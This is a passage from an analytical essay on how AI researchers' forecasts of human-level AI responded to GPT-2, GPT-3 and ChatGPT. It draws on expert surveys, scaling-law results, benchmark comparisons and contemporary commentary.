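The bestseller forecast moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought this might reflect transformer-based advances in language processing, and cited BERT as their example. GPT-2 is at least as natural an explanation, since it wrote stories and BERT did not. But the Putnam forecast moved even further, and GPT-2 had shown no mathematical ability in 2019, so researchers may have become more optimistic about many tasks at once. Each milestone also received only 36.5 forecasts on average, because each person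 answered for just three.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early researchers expected particular milestones and how early they expected human-level machine intelligence. A researcher impressed by GPT-2 could therefore have moved their forecast for a machine-written bestseller decades earlier and still have expected human-level AI in the 2060s.

### Why the survey cannot isolate GPT-2's effect

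More than three years passed between the surveys, and transformers, BERT and AlphaStar also appeared in that time. If GPT-2 had brought forecasts forward and disappointment about something else had pushed them back, the average could have stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone about GPT-2. To measure its effect, they would have needed answers to the same question from the same people in January and March 2019.

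The way they framed the question also made a large difference. People who gave years for fixed probabilities produced timelines roughly half as long as people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and the 2016 survey had found the same effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their findings about what predicts a person's timeline would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but a difference that appears in both surveys is probably real. If so, the framing of the question affected the answers more than three years of AI research did.

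The survey is still fair evidence against a large update shared by most researchers, but not against a small one. Suppose the typical researcher had treated GPT-2 as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A 50 per cent chance would have become 75 per cent. If we assume, for illustration, that the combined forecast rises by about one percentage point a year in its middle stretch, the 50 per cent date would have moved about 17 years earlier. That change would probably have shown up unless something else had cancelled it. A ratio of 1.2 would have moved the date by only about four years, which the change in wording could easily have hidden.

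The survey is also weak evidence about the people closest to GPT-2. Researchers who replied were more likely to work in universities than those who did not reply, and few of OpenAI's policy staff or the independent writers discussing timelines online published at these conferences.

The researchers' forecasts were not always accurate either. In late 2019 they gave an even chance that a program would beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games by 2024, and DeepMind published one that did in March 2020. But the 2016 respondents had overestimated progress. They expected about four of their milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were.

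### What people wrote at the time

Most commentary in 2019 discussed what GPT-2 was or whether OpenAI should release it, and didn't address when advanced AI might arrive. Even readers worried about advanced AI heard about GPT-2 largely through the debate over its release. In its March newsletter, *Want to be in the reference class "people who solve the AI alignment problem"?* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, quoted OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model. It then linked to press coverage that compared OpenAI's policy with the institute's own practice of keeping some of its research private.

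Ruder's newsletter linked to a list of breakthrough technologies chosen by Bill Gates, which included a prediction that AI assistants able to handle jobs such as booking a restaurant table would be available in one or two years. Ruder thought this reasonable for narrow domains, but he didn't connect the forecast to GPT-2. He was more reserved about GPT-2 and advised taking its records on prediction tests "with a large portion of salt", because the earlier record-holders had generally trained only on each test's own data, whereas GPT-2 had learned from a huge amount of other text.

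Howard came closer to saying that GPT-2 should change what people expected. He agreed with academic critics that it contained no real algorithmic advance, but thought they had missed the point. He argued that OpenAI had shown something "fundamentally qualitatively different" from earlier work, and that in the history of technology the hard part has usually been showing that a problem can be solved. On this view, GPT-2 could affect when later systems arrived as well as forecasts of when they would, because other laboratories can learn from a public demonstration where to put their money and effort. He did not predict a date, and his essay was about disinformation rather than general intelligence.

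The clearest claim about general intelligence appears in Gwern Branwen's *2019 News*, a summary of the year. "The theme of 2019 was scaling," he wrote, and he named GPT-2 first among his examples. The others included the image generator StyleGAN, AlphaStar, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that played chess and Go. He argued that every year made it look more likely that general intelligence could come from training a very large number of simple units for a long time on a wide variety of tasks, without the hand-built parts for symbolic reasoning that Gary Marcus recommended.

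Branwen's claim was stronger than anything in the LessWrong thread, but he did not forecast a date. GPT-2 was also only one of several results that he thought pointed the same way, so his summary doesn't show how much GPT-2 alone would have changed his mind. He expected the training to cover several kinds of data, not just text. He admitted that self-driving cars were a problem for his view, because they had made so little progress that he called them "a bitter mystery".

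He also seems to have held the theory before 2019. In a comment written after GPT-3, he said that progress in deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who already accepted what a few people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, believed about scale. If that describes his own position, GPT-2 was further confirmation of a view he already held. The website has changed since 2019, so some of the wording in *2019 News* may also have been written after that year.

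### Later recollections

Accounts written years later are harder to use. By then people knew that larger models had worked, and those who had predicted this had more reason to write about it than those who had dismissed GPT-2, or who had changed their views because of it and then changed them back.

Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, recalled in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that when staff looked at GPT-2, they also saw "all the successors to it that could be built by simply scaling it up". OpenAI had already begun research on what later became known as scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. Clark called GPT-2 one of the first warnings that predicting the next word could produce increasingly general systems.

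The trend across the four models, which OpenAI published in 2019, supports part of this memory. Staff had also seen early research results that outsiders had not, so they could reasonably change their views more than someone who had read only the paper and the samples. But Clark does not say when anyone at OpenAI then expected human-level AI, or whether GPT-2 changed that expectation.

Clark wrote that the kinds of misuse OpenAI had warned of in February 2019 all happened, but mostly much later and with much better systems. Staff had thought these dangers were imminent, but they turned out to be "further away than we thought" and, as of 2024, less significant. He attributed part of the mistake to imagining what OpenAI itself could do with the technology if it were malicious, when few other organisations had the same skill and money. Misuse could become widespread only once there were products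 that anyone could operate.

Clark also roughly estimated that training a model like GPT-2 cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024, a 200-fold fall in five years. Anyone in 2019 who was confident in scaling and wanted to predict a date had to guess at figures like this one.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was already attempting such a calculation. In *two year update on my personal ai timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled starting her report on AI timelines around May 2019, three months after GPT-2's release. She mentioned the model only to date the work and did not say it had prompted the report. Clark, looking back on the predictions he and his colleagues had made, doubted that insiders could get the timing right at all. He advised people in AI policy that imagining that something is technically possible does not make them likely to forecast when it will arrive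 or how severe its effects will be.

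## GPT-3 in 2020: why the response was stronger, and how much stronger

In the first half of 2020, OpenAI published two papers on scaling up language models. One gave a formula for how a model's predictions improve with size. The other introduced GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-3 impressed some readers who had been unsure about GPT-2, but in surveys, researchers' forecasts of human-level AI changed little until 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

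### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers on an extended version of WebText for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. They scored each model by its loss, the average penalty per token on text it had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss when the loss uses natural logarithms.

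When a model has plenty of text and training time, so that only its size holds it back, the loss follows a simple formula:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their results. The relationship is a power law, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model is small or large.

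For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, N_c/N is about 58,700 and the loss is 2.30, a perplexity of about 10. For one with 175 billion, N_c/N is about 503 and the loss is 1.60, a perplexity of about 5. The larger model's uncertainty about the next token would be equivalent to a choice among five equally likely tokens, compared with ten for the smaller model. These figures come from the formula and aren't measurements of GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different text, and trained neither model for as long as the formula assumes.

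Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and the amount of computing power. The exponent for computing power is only about 0.05, even when a developer divides that power optimally between model size and training. Halving the loss would therefore take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power.

The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A wide network with 6 layers had a loss within 3 per cent of that of a network with 48 layers, the number in GPT-2. The models predicted other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, less well than web pages, but the gap stayed roughly constant, so when their predictions improved on web pages, they improved on the other texts by a similar amount.

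The new models covered about a two-millionfold range of sizes, compared with a thirteenfold range for GPT-2's four versions. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening among the largest models, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. But their largest model was no bigger than GPT-2, so any claim about a much larger one was still an extrapolation. The formula also describes only how well a model predicts text, not the loss at which it will be able to add numbers or keep track of where someone left their dry cleaning.

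### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the extrapolation in May with eight models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged, except that some layers attended mainly to nearby text. They also doubled the length of text the models could consider, to 2,048 tokens. Most of the training text was about 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages, with Wikipedia and two collections of books added.

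OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on each task in three ways. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. The one-shot prompt added a worked example, and the few-shot prompt usually included between 10 and 100 examples. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so anything it picked up from the examples lasted only as long as the prompt.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
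|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 63.24 (with stop-word filter) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA, F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions, per cent correct | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 71.2 per cent right in the few-shot condition. This beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents, although GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone. It still did badly on some tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of judging whether a sentence follows from another.

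Examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the accuracy of the smallest model (125 million parameters) by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10. Brown and colleagues saw this pattern on many tasks and took it as a sign that larger models are better at learning from a prompt.

Brown and colleagues distinguished between a model learning a new task from the examples and using them only to recognise a task it had met in training. Translation examples could easily help by prompting recognition. They therefore added tasks that web pages were unlikely to contain in the same form, such as unscrambling words, adding three-digit numbers, and using an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition. GPT-3 had some success with these, but they left open whether it was generally learning new tasks or recognising familiar ones.

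Brown and colleagues tried to remove test passages from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model was too expensive. The remaining passages included a significant minority of LAMBADA, though Brown and colleagues' analysis found that this had a negligible effect on the score.

### What a reader of 2019 could have predicted

The GPT-2 paper gave enough data for a rough forecast of GPT-3's LAMBADA score. Over three successive increases in model size, GPT-2's accuracy rose by 6.1, 4.1 and 3.1 points per doubling. GPT-3 is about 6.8 doublings larger than GPT-2. If each doubling added 3.1 points, accuracy would rise by 21 points, from 63 to about 84 per cent.

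A more cautious reader would have expected the gains to keep shrinking. The last gain was about three quarters of the one before. If each later gain shrank at the same rate, the 6.8 doublings would add only 8 points in total, for a score of about 71 per cent.

GPT-3's zero-shot score of 76.2 lies between these forecasts and its few-shot score of 86.4 lies above both, but GPT-2 was scored differently. It reached 63.24 with the stop-word filter, which made up for its tendency to continue the sentence instead of ending it, and 52.66 without. For the few-shot test, Brown and colleagues instead showed GPT-3 several fill-in-the-blank sentences, each followed by the missing word. They mention the filter only as an earlier remedy, so they probably didn't use it in the zero-shot test.

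The fairest comparisons are between the scores without help, 52.66 for GPT-2 and 76.2 for GPT-3, and between the scores with help, 63.24 and 86.4. Both gains are about 23 points, or 3.4 to 3.5 per doubling of model size, so the slowdown visible in the GPT-2 paper did not continue.

Extrapolating from GPT-2 worked less well on Penn Treebank. GPT-2's perplexity there fell by 11 per cent with the last doubling of model size. At that rate, GPT-3 would have reached a perplexity of about 16, but it reached only 20.5. The same method would have clearly overestimated GPT-3 on this test and slightly underestimated it on the other.

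By early 2020 there was a better reason to doubt that larger models would keep improving much. Two models from other companies, with about 8 and 17 billion parameters, differed by only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, even though one was about twice the size of the other. Some researchers concluded that making models and datasets ever larger was "not the path forward". The larger model scored 68.0, so if each further doubling in size had added 1.5 points, a model of GPT-3's size would have scored 73. GPT-3 scored 3 points higher than that without examples in its prompt and 13 points higher with them.

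The GPT-2 paper gave readers no reason to expect the gain from examples. Anyone who tried fill-in-the-blank examples on the small public GPT-2 might well have found that they made its answers worse, as happened with the smallest model in the GPT-3 series. A reader also had to guess that someone would pay for the experiment. Howard had put the cost of copying GPT-2 at about $50,000, while estimates for training GPT-3 were around $5 million.

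### Why GPT-2 persuaded fewer people

Some of the features of GPT-2 that might explain why it persuaded fewer people, such as restricted access, also apply to GPT-3. OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it offered GPT-3 only through an online service that takes a prompt and returns the model's text. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis complained in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for research access while giving access to the media. Matt Gardner had made much the same complaint about GPT-2.

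The interface may still have made GPT-3 easier to appreciate. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the May paper came out with no blog post or press campaign and met "remarkably little interest from researchers". The public noticed GPT-3 after OpenAI opened the interface to some users, who could try their own prompts and show others the results. If the interface did help, ease of use mattered more than whether outsiders could inspect the model itself.

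GPT-2's lack of a new idea also doesn't explain the weaker response by itself, because GPT-3 had hardly any new ideas either. Branwen called its design "magnificently obsolete". But readers in 2020 had more reason to think a new idea was unnecessary, so the lack of one, which had made GPT-2 look unoriginal, made GPT-3 look important. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that changing a network's shape made little difference, and then GPT-3 improved greatly with almost no change of design. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion among researchers found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

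Attention to misuse certainly affected press coverage of GPT-2, but there is little evidence that it explains why forecasts did not change. OpenAI did not focus GPT-3's announcement on danger, and Branwen says hardly anyone noticed the model at first. Without the argument over its release, GPT-2 might simply have received less attention.

GPT-2's poor practical performance is a better supported explanation for the weaker response in 2019. Brown and colleagues themselves described its way of doing tasks as "far inferior to fine-tuning", citing its 4 per cent on Natural Questions and its score on CoQA. People who judged language models by their usefulness had good reason to ignore GPT-2 and to look again when GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA. That was still below the best fine-tuned systems, but GPT-3 reached it without being fine-tuned for the test.

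Branwen cared less about such tests and thought they missed most of the improvement. He would not have expected GPT-3's humour or its mostly working programming tutorials from the Penn Treebank or LAMBADA scores. He put more weight on its ability to pick up a task from a few examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also singled out the ability to do tasks with few or no examples, and called it "mostly absent" in GPT-2. The word "mostly" is fair, because GPT-2 had translated a little after seeing example pairs, though poorly enough that the result was easy to dismiss.

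Few-shot learning also answered an objection to the claim that text prediction leads to general ability. A general system should be able to take on a task that nobody prepared it for, but GPT-2's developers had to search for phrases, such as "TL;DR:", that happened to trigger a skill. With GPT-3, a user could demonstrate the task by putting a few examples in the prompt. This ability grew with model size, which gave readers a reason to expect larger models to be more flexible as well as more accurate.

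Among people who were already thinking about scaling, the response to GPT-3 was probably stronger mainly because it confirmed the trend. In 2019 Branwen was more convinced than most that size was the key. Yet he says that several models published after GPT-2 had made him think the curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 surprised him because the gains continued. Brown and colleagues extended the trend of loss against computing power by another factor of a hundred and found at most a slight departure from the power law.

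A person could reasonably learn much more about scaling from GPT-3 than from GPT-2, even if both models had impressed them equally. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose they are comparing the view that scaling will keep working far beyond GPT-2 with the view that it will soon stall. If the probability that GPT-2 beats its smaller versions is 95 per cent on the first view and 85 per cent on the second, the trend across its four sizes has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the probability of continued improvement over a further hundredfold increase in size is 90 per cent on the first view and 30 per cent on the second, GPT-3's results have a ratio of 3.

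This evidence can't separate the effects of the trend, the better scores and few-shot learning, because all three arrived in the same paper.

### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

Branwen called the view from his summary of 2019 the "scaling hypothesis", and he now offered an explanation of why size should help with reasoning as well as prediction. In his account, a large network contains many ways of predicting its training text. Some memorise examples or rely on superficial features, and these dominate early in training or when the text is limited, because they are easy to find. As the text becomes larger and more varied, memorising takes up too much of the network, and a general method can predict more of the text using less of the network.

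His example was arithmetic. He guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a method for addition would take up. Memorising the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would therefore take less space than a method, but memorising the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers would take more. On this account, GPT-2 was too small or trained too briefly to find such methods, and an ability can appear fairly suddenly when a model passes the point at which a method is more efficient than memorising.

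The explanation is plausible but rests on a guess about how the network stores information. The blogger who had defended GPT-2's grammar against Marcus made the opposite guess. In a discussion after OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT trained to write programs, the blogger suggested that these models first learn basic regularities such as grammar, then use them to store a huge amount of text in compressed form. A model asked to sort a short list might in effect average over many imperfectly stored programming tutorials. This would usually work for small numbers, but the model would not have learned that a list can be any length.

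The blogger's evidence was that such abilities came and went with the wording of the prompt, while the models' grammar hardly ever failed. Someone who really knows how to sort can do it in any context. The blogger accepted that a large enough model would eventually have to learn real methods or stop improving. But models could still gain so much from memorising that this weakness might stay hidden for a long time while they got better at imitating reasoning.

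If the blogger was right, smooth scaling curves are weak evidence about general intelligence, because memorising and understanding would both produce them for years. Tests with reworded or longer problems are more useful because memorising and understanding would lead to different results. GPT-3's success with three-digit sums slightly supports Branwen's view, though its unreliability on reworded questions supports the blogger's.

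Marcus and Davis denied that GPT-3 was an important step towards general intelligence. In one of their prompts, a lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and in GPT-3's continuation he wears the bathing suit to court. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. They wrote that GPT-2 had the same weaknesses and that "too little has changed".

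They knew that a different prompt could often get a correct answer from GPT-3. When they presented the mixture of cranberry and grape juice as a multiple-choice question about dangerous drinks, GPT-3 correctly called it safe. They argued, however, that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong reason not to trust GPT-3's answers, but a weaker argument that nothing important had changed, since the examples show that GPT-3 still made the same kinds of mistakes, not that it made them as often.

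Marcus and Davis also wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit, but it was the number of parameters that had grown about a hundredfold. GPT-3's filtered web text was roughly 14 times the size of GPT-2's training text.

The blogger, though sceptical about GPT-3's reasoning, thought Marcus and Davis had marked it unfairly. In one prompt, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask to share a neighbour's spoon, which Marcus and Davis counted as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. The blogger pointed out that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either. When a program has to continue an absurd story, the most likely continuation may also be absurd.

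### Who changed their forecasts

Few people published forecasts both before and after GPT-3 that could be used to measure its effect. Branwen changed his mind about how far scaling would go, and guessed that models with 10 trillion parameters would solve many tests, including WinoGrande, the set of pronoun problems on which GPT-2 had done poorly. He gave no probability for human-level AI by any date. Several participants in the discussion among researchers expected the improvement to continue well beyond GPT-3, but the report of that discussion contains no dates either.

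In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated even odds of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, by about 2050. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, she moved that date to about 2040. She gave several reasons for this large change, which came two years after GPT-3, so it can't be attributed to a single model.

Matthew Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines*, posted on LessWrong in December 2022, describes a later change in his views. Earlier that year he had offered to bet against people who expected advanced AI soon. His new median for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2047, and the single most likely date was about 2035. He defined its arrival as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30 per cent, and he expected AI to be highly capable well before then.

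He had believed that a language model would struggle to reason over many steps, because one mistake can ruin everything after it. Using language models, including ChatGPT, persuaded him that this was a smaller obstacle than he had thought. He also gave more weight to a forecasting model he had built, which had a median of 2037, and to the possibility that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He shortened his timelines partly because almost everyone else seemed to be shortening theirs.

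In the comments, a reader asked whether ChatGPT was an advance over GPT-3 or only revealed what skilled users could already get from it. Barnett said ChatGPT had shown him that GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought. When he had tried GPT-3 before, he could not find good prompts, and its dialogue was often incoherent. He said ChatGPT had changed his views more than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. Another commenter disagreed that the underlying ability was the same, reporting that ChatGPT solved cause-and-effect problems that an earlier version got wrong half the time.

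Barnett's case suggests that a public demonstration can change a forecast more than the underlying research result does. He could use GPT-3 himself and still underrated it. Someone who had only read the paper was even less likely to notice what the model could do.

In 2020, Branwen complained that AI researchers as a group did not learn from failed predictions. He wrote that they had no coherent account of how progress happens or why GPT-3 was possible, and he doubted that many organisations would change their approach to research. He was judging from how little researchers said in public, since nobody had yet surveyed them about human-level AI after GPT-3.

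### The surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about human-level machine intelligence four times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the questions in the first three surveys as nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey separately, using a definition that was easier to meet.

| When researchers answered | Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even-odds date | Years ahead |
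|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| Late 2019 and early 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | More than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| Mid-2022 | AI Impacts | As in 2016 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | As in 2016 | 2042 | 18 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the 2022 result that August, more than two years after GPT-3 and almost four months before ChatGPT. The even-odds date had moved only two years since 2016, a period that included BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. It then moved 12 years in little more than a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) puts the second change at 13 years, because a later analysis gives 2060 for the 2022 survey.

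A likelihood ratio puts the two changes on the same scale. If the combined forecast rises by about one percentage point a year near its middle, as assumed for the 2019 survey, moving the whole curve two years earlier raises the probability of human-level machine intelligence by the old median date from 50 to 52 per cent. That requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Moving the curve 12 years earlier raises the probability to 62 per cent, which requires a ratio of about 1.6. Researchers as a group therefore behaved as if they had learned very little about the timing from 2016 to mid-2022 and a good deal more in the following year.

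The surveys don't show what caused the jump. The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 may have contributed, and researchers may also have reacted to each other, as Barnett did. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 the year before, so a change in who answered could explain part of the jump. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they checked had responded at similar rates, so non-response is less likely to have distorted the results much.

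The earlier figures could also hide a shift after GPT-3. The 2019 and 2022 dates are almost the same, but the 2022 question set a higher standard, so researchers may have become somewhat more optimistic between the two. The 49 people who answered the original question in 2019 gave an even-odds date of 2076, 17 years later than the 2022 result. That group is too small to establish such a large change, but its answers are a reason not to claim that GPT-3 had no effect on researchers.

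Small differences between the dates mean little. From the same 2016 answers, Zhang and colleagues got 2058 and AI Impacts got 2061. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both fitting and combining the curves involve judgement. The two-year movement between 2016 and 2022 is smaller than the three-year difference between these analyses, but the 12-year movement is much larger.

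The wording of the question matters even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives 2098 as the date by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation. Their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply was 2042, 56 years earlier, although the two questions sound nearly the same. Quoting 2042 as the researchers' forecast therefore gives their answer to only one of these questions. The gap matters less for measuring change between rounds, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost constant.

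In the latest round, 10 per cent of the invited researchers responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But the organisers of the 2024 round think it probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journal that AI Impacts used to find people to invite. Those researchers could try new models before anyone else, so the survey may have missed some of the people who changed their forecasts earliest.
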